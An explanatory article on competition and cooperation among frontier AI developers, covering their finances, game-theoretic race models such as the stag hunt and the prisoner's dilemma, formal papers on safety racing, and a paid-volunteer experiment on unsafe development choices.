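# Cooperation and Competition among AI Developers

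## The developers, and what cooperation between them could mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. There are only a handful, nearly all American or Chinese. They sell to many of the same customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, and many of their leaders say this competition makes the technology more dangerous. Economists, game theorists and the companies' own staff have asked since at least the 2010s whether these companies could cooperate before they build much more powerful systems.

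### The companies

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were level at the front in late November 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes the Claude models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard of the two, reports that their best public models tie at about 174 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, and calls the frontier a two-horse race. That description somewhat understates the position of Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes the Gemini models. *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a survey of the four leading American developers by the Chinese business site 钛媒体, includes Google. The fourth is Elon Musk's xAI, maker of the Grok models, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX and is now called SpaceXAI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also develops models, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*,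 a July issue, covered new ones from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta.

After these five come smaller laboratories with famous founders. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, runs Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation when the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in July, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). In late August, its first model was still only a press rumour. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, leads Thinking Machines Lab, which has released a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run or alter it (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026).

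The leading Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, also release many of their models with open weights. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that American companies and officials fear these models are closing the gap. Open weights complicate any plan for cooperation, because no later agreement can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

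### What they compete for

The developers compete most obviously for revenue. Parekh puts Anthropic's run rate (recent sales multiplied out to a full year) at $81 billion and says OpenAI's is heading for about $70 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and OpenAI about $750 billion, in each case more than ten times the company's yearly sales. The payments are spread over many years, but the commitments make it hard for either company to choose to grow more slowly.

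Growth on this scale needs investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Small laboratories compete for money in the same market. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that Thinking Machines was in funding talks in September at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, relayed a later report that the round would total $5 billion or $6 billion.

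Much of the money goes on computing power, where the rivals already do business with each other. Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX billions to rent its computers, and Musk has reportedly admitted that SpaceX cannot compete with them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). Safe Superintelligence expects to use Nvidia's money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

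Researchers are harder to keep than chips because they can leave. Thinking Machines lost three of its six founders to competitors between October 2025 and January 2026, when the company was less than a year old, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. Finally, developers compete for reputation, above all for having the best model. In July, Musk conceded with evident reluctance that "no company has released a model as good as" Anthropic's (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

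### The worry

Safety work takes time, so a developer that spends an extra three months testing a model loses three months to any rival that skips the tests. If coming first is worth more than coming second, developers have a reason to cut testing, and each cut gives others a reason to cut further. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describes an end result in which the companies finish in about the same order as if nobody had cut testing, but they are all building riskier systems, and winning may be barely worth the effort.

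In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. These figures are averages of opinion, and nobody can check them against a track record. When the experts imagined practical countermeasures in place, five risks stayed above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not one of them, so they seem to regard racing as a grave risk that people can reduce.

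The argument assumes that being first is worth a good deal, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. In many industries it isn't, because a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from the leader's mistakes. They also argue that drug companies, which care about speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make a dangerous drug expensive for its maker. On this view, racing results at least as much from AI's current rules as from its technology.

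### Five degrees of cooperation

Cooperation, in the sense that matters here, means rivals acting for a shared interest at some cost or risk to their own position. It comes in degrees, and they run roughly from cheap to drastic:

1. Sharing safety findings. Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others formed an alliance in July 2026 to build and share open-source safety tools, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stayed out, as reported for the Chinese outlet Huxiu by 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.
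2. Common standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed it, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*.
3. Testing each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.
4. Agreed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for this in the summer of 2026, but in August, as Siegler noted, no formal agreement to slow down existed.
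5. Merging or assisting. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a promise about any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first (AI that matches people at most valuable work): "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project."

None of the first four requires anyone to stop competing. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree to maintain a certain level of safety work and still compete as hard as before on research and products.

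Cooperation is different from coordination, in which rivals match their actions to one another's, by agreement or expectation, without necessarily sacrificing anything. By Parekh's account, Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same list price for their top models. They could do this without communicating, because each can read the other's price list, and matching prices is not a sacrifice for the common good. Cooperation can also happen without coordination, as when a company publishes a safety finding that its rivals may never use. SpaceX's rental business is neither cooperation nor coordination, because it is a sale.

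Cooperation between developers can also resemble collusion against customers. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they could agree to stop, and so would companies racing to cut safety testing. But customers benefit from a price war, and competition law exists partly to keep companies from agreeing to end one. Nobody outside the companies gains from a race to skip safety tests, and people who never bought the product may get hurt. Some agreements are harder to judge because they could both protect the public and hurt customers. An agreement to delay new models, for example, could make the public safer, but it would also spare every signatory the expense of keeping up while customers waited for better products.

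### Two games

Whether rivals can cooperate depends on what each stands to gain or lose, and two simple games show most of the difference this makes. In both games, two companies each choose to be careful or to race. The numbers below are scores for how good each outcome is overall for each company, with company A's first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
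| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Both companies do best when both are careful, which brings each of them 4. Racing against a careful rival brings only 3, so a company that was sure its rival would be careful would have no reason to race. But being careful is risky, because a company gets 0 if its rival races, while racing brings at least 2 whatever the rival does.

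Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability p. Being careful gives A an expected payoff of 4p, since A gets nothing if it is careful and B races. Racing gives A an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which is when p is above 2/3. If p is 50%, A should race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and being careful has 2. If p is 90%, A should be careful, because being careful has an expected payoff of 3.6 and racing has 2.9. Even if both companies are decent and prefer the careful outcome, they will race if each puts the other's chance of being careful at 60%.

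Cooperation is harder with more developers. Suppose there are five, and one of them racing is enough to undo the benefit of the others' caution. A careful company then needs all four rivals to hold back. If their choices are independent, it must think each rival is about 90% likely to hold back before the chance that all four do so passes two-thirds.

The payoff to a company that races against a careful rival could rise from 3 to 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, for example if a short lead in AI turned out to be very profitable.

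| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. If B is careful, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is therefore better for A whatever the probability p that B is careful, because its expected payoff is 2 + 3p, which always exceeds the 4p A expects from being careful. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both were careful.

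In the assurance game, companies can solve the problem by building enough trust to raise p past the threshold, for example by letting a rival's inspectors in or publishing test results on a fixed schedule. Askell and colleagues list four other changes that help: a larger benefit when both companies are careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a company that races alone, and a worse outcome when everyone races. With the numbers in the first table, changing any one of these by a single point lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. In the second table, neither these one-point changes nor perfect trust helps, because a company certain that its rival will be careful would still race and get 5.

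It is unclear whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios called their situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer slowing down together, while any company that slows alone risks defeat. But that description fits both games, since the careful company facing a racer gets 0 in both tables. The games differ in whether a company would hold back if it knew that all its rivals were doing so. The petition's signatories imply that they would want their companies to hold back in that case, which points to the assurance game, though employees don't set company strategy and signing a petition takes little effort. The evidence for a prisoner's dilemma is that Askell and colleagues expect a close contest to raise the gain from cheating, and Epoch's index shows a tie.

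Developers may disagree about how much they would gain by racing alone. A developer that expects a reckless victory to end in disaster for itself will assign that outcome a low payoff, while one that thinks the dangers are overblown will assign it a high payoff. If one developer thinks the dangers are overblown, it will race whatever its rival does. A more worried rival that knows this will race too, because it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Evidence about the dangers therefore has a strategic use, because a convincing demonstration of risk could lower the payoff of racing alone for every developer that believes it.

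Where the prisoner's dilemma does hold, something has to change the payoffs. A 3-point penalty for racing would make care the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer would get 4 points for being careful and 2 for racing if its rival is careful, and 0 for being careful and −1 for racing if its rival races. Someone has to be able to impose that penalty. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes in which an industry polices itself, one for nuclear power plants and one for chemical makers. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator backs it with the power to punish.

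Repeated play can also keep both companies careful, without a regulator. Suppose they play the second game repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other races, then races in every later round. Racing first gains a company 1 point in that round (5 instead of 4) but loses it 2 points in every later round (2 instead of 4). Staying careful is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. That is a low bar if each company can see what the other is doing, but this is a large assumption when training runs are secret. Formal models of races add to this analysis by letting the players' positions change during the race.

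The low bar also assumes that there will be later rounds. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once. A developer that expects the next round to settle the race has little reason to fear punishment later. People in the field no longer consider such rapid progress a remote possibility. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, by some estimates, AI could be training its own more powerful successors without human help as soon as the summer of 2027.

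## When rivals race and when they hold back: the formal models

Formal models of AI races extend the simple game in which a company chooses either to be careful or to race. They add, a few at a time, details such as how careful a company is, how far ahead it is, and whether it can change course when a rival does. Their explanations of why companies race are mostly similar, but their conclusions about whether it is safer for rivals to see each other's progress appear to conflict.

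### One prize and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

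A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, sets how much the teams can differ in ability. Cutting corners can decide the race when µ is small, but rarely does when µ is large.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this last assumption close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be.) If both teams have chosen safety level s, a team that lowers its own by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where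 it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. A team therefore benefits from cutting safety whenever s is above one-half. Both teams end up at one-half, and the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

With five teams, each would have won anyway only one time in five, so the loss from the same cut is 0.002 and safety falls to one-fifth. For n teams, safety is s = µ/(en), or complete if that value is 1 or more.

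Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability, and in which every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
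| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model. Having fewer teams usually does too, but it can raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

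Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will accept almost any risk that lets it win. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, the point at which the follower could catch up only by abandoning safety. This creates an 80% chance of disaster, even though both teams would have preferred to be careful. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe without being overtaken.

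A team that knows only its own capability can't tell when a race is close. A strong team expects to win, so it can take fewer risks. A weak team takes more risks, but it wins only when all the others are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore usually safer than public knowledge. One exception is a race between two teams with µ and enmity both at 0.5, where the risk is 78% when knowledge is private and 67% when it is public.

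Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust or sharing discoveries, and reduce their number by merging. Two models from 2026 support their worry about the number of teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) suppose that an industry has fixed resources to divide between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom. They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Staying out presumably doesn't help, since a firm would still be exposed to disasters its rivals cause.

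Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three laboratories through a period of very rapid progress. The laboratories get through this period in 18 months if they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much of their resources goes to research. Gan attributes between 44% and 65% of the extra catastrophe risk to the contest for commercial leadership, depending on how dangerous full speed is. The other cause in Gan's account is that each laboratory bears only part of the hazard its speed creates, so laboratories would still go too fast even if they stopped caring who came first.

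### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Armstrong's teams choose once and can't make promises. Askell and colleagues ask what would make a company willing to be careful in the hope that its rival will be careful too. Call the company's payoff a if both are careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it cuts corners alone, and d if both cut corners. If p is the chance it gives to the rival being careful, then being careful is the better choice when

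p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Each of their five factors changes one letter in this inequality.

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A company lets outside visitors into its laboratory |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for systems they know to be safe |
| Low exposure | b rises | Joint research supplies a careful company with solutions to safety problems |
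| Low advantage | c falls | Courts make a company pay for harm caused by its shortcuts |
| Shared downside | d falls | A regulator fines every company that underinvests in safety |

In an assurance game, where a is greater than c and d is greater than b, the inequality holds when p exceeds (d − b)/((d − b) + (a − c)). In a prisoner's dilemma, c is greater than a, so no value of p is high enough.

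In practice, the factors change together. If a company wrongly thinks the technology is safe, for example, a cautious rival has less reason to trust it and more to fear from being careful alone. Askell and colleagues treat enmity as a form of exposure, because a company that hates its rival loses more when the rival wins.

When a company visibly trusts its rival more, it can give the rival a reason to trust it in return, and a visible loss of trust can likewise make the rival less trusting. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies open up to each other in small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step and each step that goes well makes the next one easier.

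They admit that a choice between careful and careless is too crude. Companies can be careful to different degrees, can neglect safety without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement. Their inequality also treats p as a fixed belief. They point out that over many rounds, what matters is how likely the rival is to be careful if the company is careful, and to cut corners if the company does. A model of this has to include companies that can observe each other's behaviour and respond to it.

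### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model when two firms that care only about profit would slow down to a safe pace without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability A grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's A is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate λ that may increase with how far A exceeds the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger, because existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold reaches their capability.

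Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. A firm's profit grows as it advances and shrinks as its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose that α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5, r is 0.15 and the unit of time is a year. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by α − β, or 10% a year. If both start at the threshold and pace, moving at speed g so that they never rise above it, each firm's profit grows by g(α − β), or 5% a year. Joint pacing is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times a firm's current yearly profit.

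Racing takes both firms above the threshold at once. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ per year, joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), or 1/(0.05 + λ).

| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.05 | 39% | 10 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
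| 0.08 | 55% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 86% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies from which neither firm would gain by departing, wherever the two of them stand. The racing strategy is simply to go at full speed always. The pacing strategy depends on position:

- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead may race a little further, then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up.
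- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and pace when they reach it. If they are slightly above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race on.

At a hazard of 0.02, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so trusting each other would not change the outcome. They would reject a binding agreement to pace even if enforcement were free. A disaster that arrives after 50 years on average hardly matters to a firm that discounts the future at 15% a year. An 18% chance of disaster within a decade would matter more to the public, but the model includes only lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the wider losses into account.

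At 0.08, both firms would be better off pacing, with 10 each instead of 7.7, but racing is still an equilibrium. A firm that paces while its rival races gets only about 3.6, because the rival pulls ahead, the danger remains, and the pacing firm's profit shrinks by 5% a year. If each firm expects the other to race whatever happens, both race, as rivals who distrust each other do in any assurance game.

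A firm that is already ahead has more control over the danger, which depends on the leader. If it slows to the pace of safety progress, it removes the danger until its rival catches up. But if the rival keeps racing, slowing down cuts the leader's annual profit growth by 15 percentage points, from 10% to −5%. If both firms slow down, each loses only 5 points, because its rival's slower progress adds back the other 10.

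These two losses are the cutoffs. Pacing together is worthwhile once the hazard reaches (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here. Racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard passes (1 − g)α, or 0.15, because a leader at the threshold would then slow down for a while even against a rival that never did. Between 0.05 and 0.15, either racing or pacing together can last. If the hazard rises with distance instead of staying constant, the same cutoffs apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

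Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and a hazard of 0.08 would move from the middle region to the region where racing can't last. Rivals therefore have a reason to share safety findings even if they never agree on speed. Greater danger also favours pacing, much as a worse shared downside does in Askell and colleagues' analysis.

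Less obviously, stronger rivalry can also help. If β rose from 0.2 to 0.25, the lower cutoff would drop to 0.025, because each firm would gain more from its rival's slowdown. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostility only does harm, because nobody can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

At a hazard of 0.08, level firms that have raced above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, the lost growth and continuing danger during the wait outweigh the value of safety to them, and they keep racing even under the pacing strategy. In this example, they reach that point after 2.3 years of racing from the threshold.

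The threat to race forever after any breach can support pacing here, as it supports care in a repeated game. For hazards up to the upper cutoff, the threat works exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. It therefore works at a hazard of 0.08 but fails at 0.02, where both firms prefer joint racing and so are not deterred by it.

However, firms that can make such threats may not use them to stay safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle region, including the 0.08 case, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing dangerously and both do better than they would by pacing. This arrangement is cooperation by any ordinary definition, but the public bears the risk.

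### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Developers usually have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a developer keeps each model hidden for a time L before deploying it. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for all of L before its rival finds out, gaining a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can't undo by retaliating.

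With the numbers above, pacing fails at a hazard below 0.05 even if the lag is very short. At 0.06 it holds only if the lag is no longer than about one year, and at 0.08 the limit is about three years. Above 0.15 it holds at any lag. Between 0.05 and 0.15, secrecy can therefore undermine pacing by turning an assurance game into something more like a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside a developer, could help by shortening the lag.

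This seems to contradict what Armstrong and colleagues found, but the two models concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are, which chance has already fixed. Each team chooses once, with no later round in which to respond, and the highest score wins for certain. The information can only show teams whether the race is close, which is when cutting corners helps them most. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals have been doing and can respond by speeding up. Each firm holds back partly because it knows its rivals can respond this way. Their model also has no finishing line. Profits rise gradually with capability, so a small lead never decides the outcome.

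The rule for deciding who wins the race matters. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a military technology. It keeps most of Armstrong's set-up but adds luck. The side with the higher score is more likely to win, and a number m sets how much more likely. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95%. Armstrong's model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees a win.

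Public knowledge then has two effects. Some rivals discover that they are far apart and relax, while others discover that they are close and cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are highly decisive. In the case they plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below m = 6 and less safe above it. This is because cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning a close race when luck plays a large part. Part of Armstrong's result still holds, since rivals who know nothing, even about themselves, are always at least as safe as rivals who each know their own strength. Frontier developers can hardly return to that state, because they constantly test their own models.

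History has examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the United States believed, partly because of Soviet boasting, that it was far behind in long-range missiles, so it quickly built more. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up a race by showing the Americans that they were close behind in a contest they had not been hurrying to win. They launched their own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it.

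Even information about what rivals are doing can backfire if trust is low. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, uses a different model in which two firms can each permanently stop development. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they never develop the technology past a certain point, because a firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

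In the next version of the model, each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop together or race forever. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows.

The sooner each firm can learn that its rival has stopped, the safer it is to stop first, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But faster news also makes it less dangerous to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one example, disaster arrives after one period of racing on average, and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods,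 they always race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if news takes less than 0.6 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even though a large one would help.

For AI developers, the most useful disclosures would show what a company is doing now, such as how fast it is training new models, and would reach rivals quickly enough for them to respond. A disclosure that only shows how close a rival is to a decisive breakthrough is riskier. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a report on a company's best internal model reveals both its speed and its position. How much that matters depends on whether a small lead in AI would be decisive, which nobody knows. Armstrong and colleagues' warning would matter more if the first company to automate its own research could gain a permanent lead than it does in a market where the leading products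 keep overtaking each other.

### What the models leave out

Several of these models allow for more than two firms, but the model of pacing does not. *Racing to Ruin* mentions that one of its results extends to any number of firms, provided that each sees immediately when another stops. Nobody has shown the same for firms that pace, or for firms that see each other only after a delay. This is difficult because the hazard depends on how far the leading firm has gone, so a single firm that races can keep everyone in danger.

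None of the models include staff. They treat a firm's capability as something it keeps, but researchers who change employers take knowledge with them. That knowledge could help a rival catch up, or help create a new competitor that was never part of an agreement to pace development. Staff moves could also make racing harder to hide. The models can't show which effect would be larger. They also treat each company as a single decision-maker, though its researchers may be more worried, or more ambitious, than its owners.

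The models leave out disagreement about the danger, which is perhaps their most serious omission. Armstrong's teams all know how safety translates into risk, and the two firms in the pacing model know where the safety threshold is and how large the hazard is above it. The firm that never stops in *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to a rival with different beliefs, but Fudenberg and Koh treat it as irrational. Real developers can disagree about the danger without being irrational. Suppose that in the worked example one firm puts the hazard at 0.02 and the other puts it at 0.08. The first expects 14.3 from joint racing and 10 from joint pacing, so it races. The second expects about 3.6 from pacing alone and 7.7 from racing, so it races too, even though it believes there is a 55% chance of disaster within ten years.

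## How people behave in experimental races

Game theorists can calculate what consistent, self-interested players would do in a race. To learn what people actually do, researchers have paid volunteers to compete in experimental races. The stakes are tiny and the volunteers don't run AI companies, but experimenters can change one feature of the race at a time, which is impossible in the real one.

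### The model behind the experiment

The most direct experiment on AI races grew out of a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which is based on evolutionary game theory. Players meet in pairs, and those who earn little tend to copy those who earn more, so successful strategies spread without anyone working out the best one.

In each round of the race, players choose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe player moves at speed 1 and pays a small amount for precautions. An Unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. The chance of a setback is p for a player who is always Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who is Unsafe only some of the time. Han and colleagues compare three strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, and Conditionally Safe, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's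 last move.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two Safe players share the prize, as do two Unsafe players. If s is 1.5, the Unsafe pair reach it 1.5 times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p, so they earn 1.5(1 − p) times as much per round as the Safe pair. Both players are therefore better off playing Safe if p is above 1/3 (in general, 1 − 1/s). But an Unsafe player who meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. In a population split evenly between the two types, Unsafe players therefore earn more as long as p is below 7/9, or 78% (in general, 1 − 1/(3s)). Han and colleagues call the range from 33% to 78% the dilemma zone, because everyone there would be better off playing Safe, but Unsafe play spreads.

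The conditional strategy doesn't help in a short race, because a reckless rival is already ahead by the time a Safe player responds. Careful strategies do much better in long races, where steady income matters more than a distant prize.

### The race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this into a game for people. They recruited 471 volunteers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each volunteer played a company in a single race against one anonymous rival.

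In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step, and Unsafe moved a player one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. Each player then saw the other's choice and both players' positions. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each.

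Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The 100-unit prize was worth £2, and everyone who finished also got a £2 fee.

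These are the expected earnings, in units, of players who never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

The race is an assurance game in the 60% and 90% groups. In the 60% group, a player should play Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to play Safe. In the 90% group, that threshold falls to 3%.

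However, players who can change their choice between rounds can exploit a rival who always plays Safe. Playing Unsafe in one of nine rounds is enough to win by half a step. Even in the 90% group, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so it is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout.

### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe more than half the time in every group: 64.0% in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe.

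The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the other two behaved. It was somewhat more reckless than the others, with p just under 0.05 for each comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so risk was not the only difference between the groups, although nationality did not clearly predict people's choices.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. If the rival had just been Unsafe, the odds that the player would be Unsafe more than doubled, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. This estimate comes from an unplanned analysis, and the size of the effect depends on the method. The preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, gives an effect about half as large that narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come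 from pairs that settled into a careful or reckless race together. Copying is still plausible, since it is among the most common strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

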